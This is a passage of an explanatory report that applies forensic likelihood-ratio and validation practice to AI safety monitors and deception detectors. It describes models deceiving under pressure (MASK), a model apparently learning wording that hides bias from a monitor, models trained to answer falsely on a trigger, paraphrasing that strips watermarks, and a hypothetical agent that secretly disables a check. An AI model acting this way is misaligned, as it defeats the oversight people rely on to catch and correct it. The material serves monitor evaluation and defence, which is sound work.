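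These limits still apply when a curve is fitted to the scores, even though the curve continues beyond the last test case. *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* (Morrison and Poh, 2018) describes a case in which the voice on a mobile-phone recording belonged to one of two sisters, who each made five recordings on the same phone. Bell curves fitted to those ten recordings gave an LR of more than a billion billion in favour of the younger sister. Ten recordings can't support such a number, which depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curves far from any data.

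### Capping the ratio

In 2016, Peter Vergeer and four colleagues proposed capping LRs with a method called empirical lower and upper bounds. The method replaces any LR beyond a bound with the bound itself. To find the upper bound, it adds one imaginary error of each kind to the test results and checks whether decisions based on the system would still be better than those based on an LR of 1 for every case.

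For the monitor above, let $t$ be the LR at which somebody would act. Relative to the cost of missing every attack, the expected cost of using the monitor is the miss rate plus $t$ times the false-positive rate. If $t$ is above 1, someone who always had an LR of 1 would never act and would miss every attack, at a cost of 1. The monitor is therefore worth using if

$$\frac{10+1}{100+1}+t\times\frac{0+1}{3000+1}<1$$

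which holds for $t$ up to about 2,700. In the sisters case, the same calculation limits the LR to 5, the number of recordings of each sister. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms.bayeserror module*, part of a software library for LR systems, includes this method.

A cap gives a score just past the bound the same LR as one far past it, although the second is probably stronger evidence.

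### Averaging over what is unknown

The usual way to calibrate a monitor is to estimate the parameters of the score distributions and then treat the estimates as exact. Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, instead average over all the parameter values that the calibration data leave plausible:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{\int P(E\mid\theta,H_1)\,P(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta}{\int P(E\mid\theta,H_2)\,P(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta}$$

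Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters, $D$ is the calibration data, and $P(\theta\mid D)$ is how plausible each value of $\theta$ is given the data.

When a monitor's error rates are uncertain, the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio (LR) should be averaged separately. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attacks, and its false-positive rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The LR of a flag is then either 9,000 or 90. The chance that a harmless prompt raises a flag is the average of the two false-positive rates, 0.505%, so the correct LR is 0.9/0.00505, or about 178. This is much closer to 90 than to 9,000 because the 1% rate would produce nearly all the false alarms. Averaging the two LRs directly gives 4,545, and averaging their logs gives 900, both too high.

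Brümmer and Swart assumed that scores follow bell curves with unknown means and widths. Averaging over the unknowns gives curves with thicker tails, so extreme scores produce less extreme LRs. They tested this on speaker-recognition scores, drawing 1,000 random calibration sets of each size. With three speakers (9 same-speaker and 27 different-speaker scores), their method led to clearly fewer wrong decisions than the usual one, which produced overconfident LRs. The gap narrowed with ten speakers (30 same-speaker and 405 different-speaker scores).

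The average still depends on what the developer assumes before seeing any data. The table shows this for the monitor that caught 90 of 100 attacks and flagged none of 3,000 harmless prompts.

| Method | LR of a flag |
|---|---|
| Raw error rates | infinite |
| 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate | 900 |
| Empirical upper bound | 2,700 |
| Bayesian average, all error rates equally plausible beforehand | 2,700 |
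| Bayesian average, Jeffreys prior | 5,400 |

The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. It doubles the LR because the test contains no false alarms to offset the extra weight near 0. A developer who needs an LR above 2,700 should collect more harmless cases instead of looking for a favourable prior.

Morrison and Poh compared these methods with a version of logistic regression that adds two imaginary cases at every score in the calibration data, one labelled as a match and the other as a non-match. The imaginary cases have a small total weight. Adding them flattens the fitted line and pulls every LR towards 1. In the sisters case, the LR in favour of the younger sister fell to 4.6, compared with 2,439 for a Bayesian average.

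Morrison and Poh prefer this version because real scores often don't follow bell curves. On one set of voice scores, it had a Cllr of 0.290, while the Bayesian method, which assumed bell curves of equal width, had 0.374. Ordinary logistic regression did best, at 0.261, so pulling the LRs towards 1 made them less accurate on average. The loss of accuracy was much larger on glass fragments, where Cllr rose from 0.021 to 0.104. Morrison and Poh accept some loss because a court should be especially wary of overstating evidence. A safety team may not want to accept it for every action, since understating the evidence leads to missed attacks.

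None of these methods protects against a change in traffic. Brümmer and Swart report that their scores shifted slightly between calibration and test, and that neither of the methods they compared could handle the shift. Their average accounts for uncertainty about the parameters of the calibration data, but assumes that the same parameters apply to the case being judged.

### Should a likelihood ratio carry an interval?

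A developer could also report the monitor's LR as "between 90 and 9,000". Forensic scientists have argued for years about whether such intervals make sense.

Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2016) argue in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty* that a likelihood ratio (LR) should not be reported with an interval. They treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, which they define by a bet. If someone is indifferent between betting on rain tomorrow and entering a lottery with a 30% chance of winning the same prize, that person's probability of rain is 30%. This single number already includes everything the person is unsure about. An LR is the ratio of two such probabilities, so it is also a single number, with no true value for an interval to surround.

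Brümmer and Swart object on more practical grounds that if a practitioner reports an average log LR plus or minus a standard deviation, the court has no rule for turning the two numbers into a decision. Using the average alone would be a mistake, like using 900 instead of 178 in the example above.

*Uncertainty and LR* (2016), a reply to Taroni and colleagues, argues that a court needs to know how uncertain a likelihood ratio (LR) is to judge how reliable the evidence is. It also objects that Taroni and colleagues present their own choices as matters of logic. *Admitting to uncertainty in the LR* (2016) takes a middle position. It says that a properly averaged value may eventually replace an interval, but that at the time practitioners could calculate one only in the simplest cases. Lund and Iyer doubt that averaging over several models would be enough, because it would not show how much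 the LR depends on the analyst's assumptions.

*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) offers a way to use an expert's interval for a likelihood ratio (LR), such as 100 million to 10 billion. Putting the two ends into Bayes' rule may lead the recipient to opposite decisions. The recipient should instead treat the expert's statement as evidence and work out their own LR for it. It helps to know what intervals the expert has given in past cases where the truth was known.

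Intervals also require choosing a coverage level, such as 95% or 99%, and *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* calls that choice arbitrary. Its sequel proposes a compromise in which practitioners report one number, already moved towards 1 to allow for imprecision. Morrison and Poh would still measure the imprecision, but only to decide whether the system is good enough to use.

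This compromise suits monitors. Software that decides whether to block an account needs a single number, and 178 is the right number for a single flag. The developer also needs the interval, because it shows whether more testing could change the decision. If the false-positive rate is 1%, another 1,000 harmless prompts should produce about ten false alarms, and the LR would move close to 90. If the rate is 0.01%, they will probably produce none, and the LR would move close to 9,000.

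The interval also matters when one monitor raises several flags. Squaring 178 for two flags gives about 32,000, which is too high even if the monitor's errors on the two prompts are independent at any given false-positive rate. The correct figure is about 16,000, because the same unknown rate applies to both flags.

### Wrong labels

More test cases do not help if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose 0.5% of a "harmless" test set is actually harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of those cases. It will then appear to have a false-positive rate of at least 0.45%, even if it never flags a harmless prompt. The measured LR of a flag cannot exceed 0.9/0.0045, or 200, however large the test set is. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the harmless set is mislabelled, $d$ is the catch rate and $f$ is the true false-positive rate, then

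$$\text{measured LR}=\frac{d}{(1-\varepsilon)f+\varepsilon d}\le\frac1\varepsilon$$

provided that the monitor catches the mislabelled cases at the same rate as other harmful ones. A monitor with a true LR of 9,000 would appear to have one of 196. Harmless cases in the harmful set limit passes in a similar way. If 5% of the "attacks" are harmless, the monitor will correctly pass nearly all of them, and a pass will seem to have an LR of at least about 0.05.

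Having people check the apparent false alarms for labelling errors takes little work, since there are usually few of them. They should also check a random sample of the cases labelled harmless that the monitor passed. Otherwise, they will move the mislabelled attacks that the monitor caught into the harmful set and leave behind those it missed, which makes the catch rate look too high.

Labels can also make a monitor look better than it is, especially if they come from a model that misses the same attacks. Suppose a language-model judge correctly labels 70 of 100 real attacks, and the monitor catches 68 of those 70 but none of the other 30. The measured miss rate is 2 in 70, or about 3%, but the true rate is 32%. A pass would then seem about eleven times stronger as evidence of innocence than it is.

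Label errors can be hard to notice when a benchmark applies a narrow test to complicated behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an example from MASK, a benchmark that measures how often models lie under pressure. A model plays an assistant at a church with a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The model admits that the staff know of a minor pest problem, but invents reassuring details about where the pests are and who is dealing with them. MASK labels the reply honest because it doesn't contradict the one statement the benchmark checks, that the staff know about the rodents. A language model that judged the whole transcript labelled the reply deceptive.

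The judge's verdicts often differed from the benchmark's labels, and when the three Google DeepMind researchers read the transcripts, they frequently agreed with the judge. They note that such labelling errors matter less for comparing the honesty of different models, which was MASK's original purpose. Anyone using the labels to test a detector on individual replies should find the errors much more serious.

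### When is a model really lying?

Voice comparison has much better labels than deception detection. Researchers know who is speaking on a test recording because they asked that person to make it, as with the two sisters. Whether a model is being deceptive depends on what it is trying to do and what it believes, and nobody can observe either directly. Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They give three reasons for thinking that nobody yet has a set of examples that researchers can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.

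Behaviour can mislead people without any plan behind it. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been hiding its bias from the monitor, or it may only have learned that this wording earned rewards. Telling these apart would require experiments that change what the monitor can detect and measure whether the model adapts.

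The second is role-play. In a MASK scenario, a model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, which suggests it was writing fiction. When the researchers asked several models whether prompts like these were likely in real use, most found them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. These questions may have made the models suspicious, so the answers don't prove that a model recognises the fiction while playing the part.

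The third is that a prompt may change what the model takes to be true. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, models in MASK scenarios almost always stopped role-playing when told to. A benchmark that labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore be counting a sincere mistake as dishonesty.

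Labels based on a model's written reasoning avoid some of this ambiguity, because a model sometimes states its intention to deceive. But any deception the model doesn't mention in its reasoning is labelled honest. A detector could then get a perfect score just by recognising talk of deception, and the test would not show whether it works on models that don't write down their plans.

Another proposal avoids labelling individual statements. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has a lie detector. If that player wins more than half the games, the detector is probably useful. Such a result would be good evidence that the detector works in the game, but it would not give a likelihood ratio for any particular flag.

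### Staged and natural deception

The case for staged examples is partly that they are available and partly that different kinds of deception may have something in common. A model that deceives strategically often has to say something it takes to be false, so a detector trained on simple lies might also detect more elaborate ones. Researchers can already steer a model's behaviour fairly well using a direction in its activations derived from a single pair of prompts, which gives some hope that simple examples generalise.

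Staged tests may also make detection look too easy, because models trained to lie often admit it when asked, whereas a strategic deceiver would try to avoid detection. Different kinds of deception may also have no common internal cause. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often makes a certain type of attack because its search keeps finding such moves, even though no component of the program represents the attack. They claim that nobody can currently test whether detectors work on natural deception, but they don't predict that detectors will fail.

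Later work has made the examples somewhat less artificial. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their own answers were to be correct, and used low reported belief as a sign of deception. The AUROC was as high as 0.99 when the prompt told the model to give a false answer, but at most 0.89 for "emergent" deception, where the scenario pressured the model but did not ask it to lie. Some of these scenarios came from MASK, so the role-play problem remains. A language model assigned the labels after examining the reasoning and the answer. It agreed fairly well with human annotators (an F1 of 0.916 on deceptive replies), but if even 2% of its "honest" labels were wrong in the way described above, no detector would appear to have an LR above 50.

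Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a morning timestamp. The method was less effective here because some of these models reported high belief in their false answers. The models may have been concealing what they knew, or the training may have changed which answer they treated as correct. Asad and colleagues cite Cooney and colleagues (2026), who found that other detectors performed much worse on models trained to deceive than on models prompted to lie. A detector's success on one kind of staged deception is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another staged kind, and even weaker evidence that it will work on deception that arises naturally.

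However, this uncertainty affects only the catch rate in the LR, which has to come from staged cases. A developer can measure the false-positive rate on real traffic, as long as deception is rare there. The table shows what happens if a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches 90% of staged deception but a different share of natural deception.

| Share of natural deception caught | LR of a flag | LR of a pass |
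|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

If the monitor catches 5% of natural deception, a flag is still fairly strong evidence and deserves an investigation. A pass would be almost no evidence of honesty, even though it appeared to cut the odds of deception to a tenth in the staged tests. Developers therefore have much more reason to act on a deception monitor's flags than to treat its passes as evidence that a model is honest.

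Even a flag's strength as evidence depends on the population being monitored. A detector that reacts to any false statement might flag 0.1% of ordinary replies but half of all replies in interactive fiction. On a storytelling service, a flag would then have a likelihood ratio (LR) of at most 2 for strategic deception against harmless role-play.

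## What do courts and forensic scientists require before a result is used?

A developer can calibrate a monitor and cap its likelihood ratios (LRs) but still not know whether the results are good enough to act on. Forensic practitioners have to decide whether their own results are good enough before they testify, and a judge may then decide the same question again. The practitioners' rules are more useful to a monitor's developer than the courts' rules, because they cover in detail how well the test data match the case.

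### The 2021 consensus on voice comparison

In 2021, Morrison and colleagues published a consensus on when a voice-comparison system is good enough for its output to be used in court. It grew out of a September 2019 meeting of twelve researchers, practitioners and legal specialists, and 13 authors and 7 supporters endorsed it. Its recommendations are not binding, and they apply to systems that calculate numerical likelihood ratios from measurements and statistical models. A practitioner who follows them works through these steps.

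1. State the two propositions, the relevant population and the conditions of both recordings, and explain them to the court.
2. Find calibration and validation data that represent that population and reflect those conditions. In each test pair, one recording should resemble the questioned recording and the other the known recording.
3. Keep the speakers in the validation data out of every stage of training, including calibration, and use enough speakers to give stable results. (The consensus sets no number.)
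4. Run the system on the test pairs without giving it the answers. Report Cllr and a Tippett plot, which shows the spread of LRs for each kind of pair.
5. Stop if no suitable data exist, if Cllr is above 1, or if the plot shows that the LRs are miscalibrated.
6. Otherwise, compare the recordings in the case and check the LR against the range seen in validation.

For the last step, Morrison and colleagues give the example of a system whose likelihood ratios ranged from 1/1,000 to 100 in validation but reached 10,000 in the case. The most likely explanation is a mistake, such as calibration data from the wrong population. A likelihood ratio just beyond the validation range would be reasonable.

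The order of the steps keeps practitioners from overlooking poor data because of an impressive LR. Someone who has to stop at step 5 never learns what LR the system would have reported.

### Why a weak system can pass

Morrison and colleagues accept any well-calibrated system with a Cllr below 1, however weak it is. An uninformative system has a Cllr of 1, so a lower Cllr means the court gets some useful information. A weak but well-calibrated system already produces LRs close to 1, so rejecting it would penalise the same weakness twice.

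It could also discard weak results that together amount to strong evidence. Dismissing a result just because it is weak is a form of the defence attorney's fallacy.

This argument assumes that somebody will weigh the LR with other evidence, but software that blocks accounts automatically does not do this. Suppose a monitor reports an LR of 2,000 for 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless prompts, and an LR of 0.1 for everything else. Its Cllr is 0.30, well below 1, but the correct LR for the prompts it scores at 2,000 is 90. In the earlier cost example, where 1 prompt in 10,000 was misuse, blocking an account required an LR of 1,000. The software would therefore block about 10,000 innocent users per million prompts, at a cost of \$5 million, to prevent \$450,000 of harm.

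A careful practitioner would have stopped at step 5, because the flags are badly miscalibrated. But the fault affects only 1% of harmless prompts and would be hard to see on an ordinary Tippett plot. A monitor's developer should therefore treat a Cllr below 1 as a minimum requirement, and also check that acting on the likelihood ratios gives a lower expected loss than ignoring them at the operator's actual base rate and thresholds.

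### Who decides that the data are good enough?

Suppose the questioned recording was made in a moving car and the only available test recordings were made in parked cars. No formula shows whether the difference matters, so Morrison and colleagues say that deciding whether the data are sufficient is a subjective judgement, and that practitioners should tell the court this.

Practitioners can support the judgement with research on how changing the data affects their system, and with measures of mismatch such as differences in background noise, duration or bandwidth. They should also describe the data in enough detail that a second practitioner can form an independent opinion and the court can disagree with the judgement.

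Subjective judgement introduces less bias early in the process than at the end. An expert who listens to two voices and declares a match may already know that the police have other evidence against the suspect, and this could influence the decision. Under the consensus, the practitioner judges the data first, and the system then calculates the LR, which leaves much less room for bias.

A monitor's developer must make the same judgement with fewer safeguards. The developer could try several test sets and publish only the most flattering results, with no opposing lawyer to ask about the others. The developer could restore some protection by recording which data they chose, and why, before running the test. Measures of mismatch may be less helpful for monitors, since the size of the shift did not predict how well the injection detectors performed in Biswas's tests.

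### Translating the rules for monitors

Most of the consensus has a fairly natural equivalent for monitors, but each equivalent has limits.

| Rule for voice comparison | Equivalent for a monitor | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| State the propositions and population | Name the type of misuse, the policy that defines it and the service whose harmless traffic is the comparison | Policies and customers change |
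| State the conditions | List the language, length, number of turns, monitored model and monitor settings | Attackers can choose many of the conditions |
| Use data that reflect the case | Label recent traffic from the same service and collect attacks in the same format | Nobody can sample attacks that don't exist yet |
| Hold out test speakers | Hold out whole attack families, user groups and monitored models | Attack families have no clear boundaries |
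| Report Cllr and a Tippett plot | Report both, and add results at the real base rate | A Cllr below 1 doesn't justify automatic action |
| Check the LR against the validation range | Count the inputs that fall outside the range | Some fall outside every day by chance |
| Stop if the data do not fit | Withhold the LR | The traffic keeps arriving |

Speakers are easy to hold out because each voice belongs to one person. When Morrison and colleagues use cross-validation to test a recording of speaker A against one of speaker B, they remove every score that involves either speaker from the calibration data. A monitor's developer could test an attack the same way, by removing every calibration case that shares its attack family, user group or monitored model. With ten attack families, ten user groups and five models, all equally common and evenly mixed, about 65% of the attacks would remain for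 calibration (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8).

A random split is much more lenient than holding out whole attack families, because attacks built from the same template can end up in both the training and the test data. But holding out whole families can be too strict, because many attackers copy prompts the developer has already seen, whereas the speakers in a court case will be new to the system.

Developers should therefore report separate miss rates for familiar and new attack families. Suppose 80% of attacks reuse known templates, and the monitor misses 1% of those and 40% of the rest. The overall miss rate of 8.8% would greatly overstate the protection against someone who can invent a new attack.

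The rule that validation data must match the conditions of the case is the hardest to apply to AI monitors. In a court case, the recordings already exist, so a practitioner can study them and look for matching data. But an attacker can study a monitor's published validation results and then choose a language or format that the tests left out. Validation on past attacks can't rule this out, even if the data closely match recent traffic.

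The range check has to account for the number of inputs. Suppose a developer validates a monitor on 3,000 harmless prompts and the traffic stays the same. Each new harmless prompt then has a 1 in 3,001 chance of getting a lower LR than all of them. A service with a million inputs a day should expect about 330 of these prompts daily, so a single one isn't suspicious. Five thousand in one day would suggest that the traffic had changed.

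When a forensic practitioner stops, the court still has the rest of the evidence, but a service that switches off its monitor must either block its traffic or leave it unchecked. The operator can instead withhold the likelihood ratios and keep the raw scores. Scores often rank cases fairly well even after their calibration has failed, so the operator could use them to choose which inputs to review first while collecting new calibration data.

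### Validation in advance or for one case

The consensus allows two kinds of validation. In anticipatory validation, a laboratory tests its system under conditions it expects to meet, such as telephone calls compared with police interviews. When a case arrives, the practitioner judges whether the conditions in an existing validation report are close enough to those of the case. If the case falls between several reports, the practitioner may interpolate, or even extrapolate, but must explain this when giving the result. In case-by-case validation, the practitioner collects new data for a single case.

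The developer of a monitor that judges millions of inputs has to rely mainly on validation done in advance, and the number of conditions to test grows quickly. Four languages, five ranges of length, three products and two monitored models make 120 combinations. Testing each on 3,000 harmless prompts would take 360,000 labelled prompts, and every new model would add another 60 combinations. Interpolation could reduce the work, for example by estimating results for 5,000-token prompts from tests at 500 and 50,000 tokens. The developer should still test some prompts of intermediate length, because performance may not change smoothly with length.

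Trial-based calibration, which chooses new calibration recordings for each voice comparison, automates part of the case-by-case approach. But it doesn't test the recalibrated system on separate data, so someone would still have to validate the whole procedure in advance, including its rule for when to give no result.

Case-by-case validation is feasible for the few decisions with serious consequences. Suppose a company is deciding whether to report a user to the police. An analyst could collect 300 harmless transcripts from similar users of the same product and run the monitor on them. Checking the labels would take 30 hours at six minutes each. If the monitor flagged none of them and caught 90% of comparable attacks, its flag would support an LR of about 90. The company could then use that LR to weigh the flag, instead of an error rate from its general traffic.

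### Can expert listening be validated with fewer tests?

The consensus doesn't cover experts who compare voices by listening to them and measuring features such as pitch and vowels. This is a pressing problem in the UK, where a 2021 Act put the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales on a statutory footing and the Regulator's 2023 code requires practitioners to show that their methods are valid (Singh and Devi, *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, 2026). But in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes (2023) counted only about five UK practitioners working alone and one firm with four analysts.

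The three researchers argue that nobody can separate the listener's method from the listener. Even to measure average pitch, an analyst has to decide whether the recording is clean enough, which passages are comparable and which software settings to use. Validating every feature under every condition and for every accent would be an enormous task, and many measurements are estimates with no known true value. They therefore propose testing the analyst's competence.

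Their example is a mock case with one pair of recordings. Brown picked nine candidate pairs from a government collection that Kirchhübel, the analyst, had not worked with, and a panel of three chose the most suitable. In one recording a speaker reported a crime, and in the other a speaker asked about buying a car. Only one of the recordings had come through a telephone. Kirchhübel analysed the pair as an ordinary case. Foulkes then analysed it without knowing the answer, but used sound files that Kirchhübel had edited. Foulkes also audited Kirchhübel's work. Both correctly concluded that the evidence favoured a single speaker. Kirchhübel called the support "moderately strong" and Foulkes called it "moderate".

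Morrison replied with an article whose title included the phrase "a single test pair does not a method validation make". The three researchers quote it in their answer, *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists*. Morrison suggested that a practical validation set might include between the upper tens and the lower hundreds of speakers, and that expert listeners who could not manage that should use automatic systems instead.

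The three researchers respond that 200 tests at ten hours each would take 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks, and that a new type of case could require another 200 tests. They add that some recordings are too poor for automatic systems. They also say Morrison misread their proposal, because the single pair was one item in a portfolio of tests that each practitioner would build over a career.

Morrison's statistical argument is stronger. Someone who guesses will get one pair right half the time, so a correct answer can at most double the odds that an analyst is competent. Showing with 95% confidence that an analyst's error rate is below 5% would take 59 pairs without a mistake, or about 590 hours of work. A portfolio might eventually contain that many, but they would be spread over different accents and channels and reveal little about any one accent or channel. The audit helps because it can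 expose poor reasoning behind a correct answer, but two experts with similar training may make the same mistakes.

The same question arises for the people and language models that review a monitor's flags, but the practical objection mostly doesn't apply to them. At six minutes per review, a person could judge 200 known cases in 20 hours. A language model that takes four seconds per input could do it in about 13 minutes. A safety team can also mix known cases into the ordinary queue so that reviewers don't realise when they are being tested. Kirchhübel and colleagues consider such covert tests impractical for small firms, which would have to fake a customer's whole enquiry. Large-scale testing is much harder when each investigation takes days, and an audit of a few cases may then be the best available check.

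### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

US courts have two main tests for scientific evidence. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court rejected an early lie detector because the science behind it had not gained general acceptance in its field. Some states still apply this test. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made federal judges the gatekeepers of scientific evidence. It gave them five factors to consider:

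- whether anyone can test the method
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control its use
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony in US federal courts must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The side offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. According to the US judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a 2023 amendment added this standard of proof to the rule because many courts had treated the requirements as affecting how much weight the evidence deserved, not whether to admit it.

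The last requirement is closest to the forensic consensus, because a method can be reliable in general but not for a particular recording. ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science, has parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting. It covers forensic work in general, so it doesn't include instructions for testing a monitor.

Courts have sometimes admitted weak voice evidence. *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017) cites a list of published US rulings from 1967 to 1999 in which courts admitted voice comparisons 22 times and excluded them 15 times. Most of this testimony relied on voiceprints (pictures of sound), which scientists had criticised almost from the start. In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a federal judge excluded such a comparison, partly because its error rates were unknown and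 varied widely with the conditions of the analysis.

That objection applies to many monitors, including the injection detectors that Biswas tested, whose miss rates depended heavily on the attacks. An expert who quoted a single "known error rate" for such a monitor would mislead the court.

Judges have said less about automatic voice comparison. In *United States v. Ahmed* (2015), a federal court in New York held a long hearing on testimony based partly on an automatic system, but a plea deal ended the case before the judge ruled. In *R v Slade* (2015), an English court declined to admit automatic results but did not decide whether such evidence could ever be admissible.

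These tests become relevant if someone offers a monitor's output as evidence in court, for example when prosecuting a user for hacking. An AI company doesn't have to satisfy any of them to suspend an account under its own policies.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies only to expert testimony, so it would not apply to an AI company employee who testifies that a monitor gave a defendant's prompt a score of 0.99 but has no idea how the monitor works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives a similar example, a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition program. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin describes the same gap in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), writing that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

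Proposed Rule 707 was meant to fill this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the version published for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad a term. They also disagreed about whether good validation tests could ever replace an expert.

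In May 2026 the committee prepared a new draft limited to artificial intelligence. The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side. But the committee did not propose it for public comment, and its parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

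The committee's draft note on the rule is still a useful guide to what a judge might ask. It suggests considering whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. Both questions closely match the voice-comparison consensus. It also covers what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. A developer who replaces a monitor every week and deletes the old versions could not reproduce a disputed score.

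The draft would not necessarily require anyone to explain how the monitor works internally. If no one can explain a system's reasoning, an expert could still describe how it was trained and use validation studies to show that its error rate is low. This would help developers of activation probes, who may know how often a probe is right without knowing exactly what it detects.

### AI watermarks and the Daubert factors

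In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) applied the Daubert factors to another kind of AI detector, the watermark detector. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's text. For example, the model may choose words from a secret list more often than it would by chance, so that a detector can count them. They tested three watermarking methods (KGW, Unigram and an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text) on 30 watermarked texts each, then had a small language model paraphrase the texts several times.

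| Result | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked texts missed before paraphrasing | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Paraphrases that removed a detected watermark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Paraphrased human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |
| Forensic readiness score, out of 60 | 37 | 40 | 35 |

Tamim and Khan judged that all three methods satisfied two of the five Daubert factors, testability and peer review. All three failed on error rates and standards. The methods partly satisfied the fifth factor, general acceptance, because researchers accept them but forensic practitioners do not.

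The readiness score adds up marks for 12 criteria, including documentation and accessibility as well as reliability. To pass, a method needs 40 points and must meet three of the criteria checks set as mandatory. Unigram passed with exactly 40 points, although it missed 83% of its own watermarks. Tamim and Khan present this as a finding about scorecards, since marks for good documentation can offset poor detection. A scorecard for monitors should therefore set a minimum for each essential property instead of relying on the total.

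The 100 of 100 result is weaker evidence that paraphrasing removes watermarks than it seems. The 100 paraphrases came from the nine texts in which the detector had found a KGW watermark, so they are not independent tests. All the texts were also only 50 tokens long, which gave the detectors little to count. Google's own version of SynthID-Text may perform differently.

Tamim and Khan also go too far in treating a positive result as worthless. They imagine a defence lawyer who paraphrases the prosecution's text until the detector no longer flags it, and they say the evidence has then "evaporated". But a later paraphrase doesn't change how somebody wrote the original text, which the detector did flag. KGW's high miss rate mainly weakens a negative result. KGW caught 30% of unaltered watermarked texts and flagged none of the 237 human ones. If those 237 were independent, the 95% upper bound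 on its false-positive rate would be about 1.3%, and dividing 30% by that bound would give a flag an LR of about 24. By the reasoning of the voice-comparison consensus, a court could use such evidence.

Paraphrasing can remove the evidential value of a flag from the SynthID-Text detector. The published figures imply that the detector flagged at most 14 of the 236 paraphrased watermarked texts, or 6%. It flagged 5.4% of the paraphrased human texts, so a flag on a paraphrased text has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Before relying on a flag, a court would need other evidence about whether anyone had paraphrased the text before the detector scored it.

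## What should a monitor's report contain?

A monitor's report should show a reader who has never used the monitor which hypotheses its likelihood ratio (LR) compares, which data produced the LR and when to disregard it. The voice-comparison consensus calls for all of this in court cases, and for a monitor most of it fits on one page. The example below and its numbers are invented.

### One score, two likelihood ratios

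Suppose a company's coding agent spends three hours repairing a failing test suite in the company's own software and produces an 80,000-token transcript. An activation probe gives the transcript a score of 0.97. The developer trained and calibrated the probe on short chats. A colleague has since collected 2,000 harmless agent transcripts and staged 100 more in which the agent secretly switches off a check. For simplicity, assume the probe scores misbehaviour equally well in short chats and agent transcripts.

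| Score | Misbehaviour | Harmless chats | Harmless agent transcripts | LR from chats | LR from agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 60% | 0.02% | 1.5% | 3,000 | 40 |
| 0.50 to 0.95 | 25% | 2% | 18.5% | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| Below 0.50 | 15% | 98% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Harmless agent transcripts reach the top band 75 times as often as harmless chats, perhaps because they are so much longer. If 1 session in 5,000 involves misbehaviour, the likelihood ratio (LR) of 3,000 from calibrating on chats makes the probability of misbehaviour about 38%, while the LR of 40 from calibrating on agent transcripts makes it about 0.8%. With the losses assumed earlier for reviews, blocks and missed attacks, a review is worthwhile above an LR of 5 and a block above 500. Using the chat calibration would therefore lead to shutting the agent down, while using the agent calibration would lead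 to a review of the transcript.

### The complete report

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Propositions | The agent disabled or evaded a check without permission and hid it, or it did not |
| Relevant population | Harmless sessions of the same agent on the company's own code, July to September |
| Conditions | 80,000 tokens, 140 tool calls, English, agent model 4, probe version 12 |
| Coverage | All sessions of this agent since 1 July, but no training runs |
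| Mismatch | Length, tools and model match the calibration data, but only 30 of the 2,000 harmless transcripts involve repairing tests |
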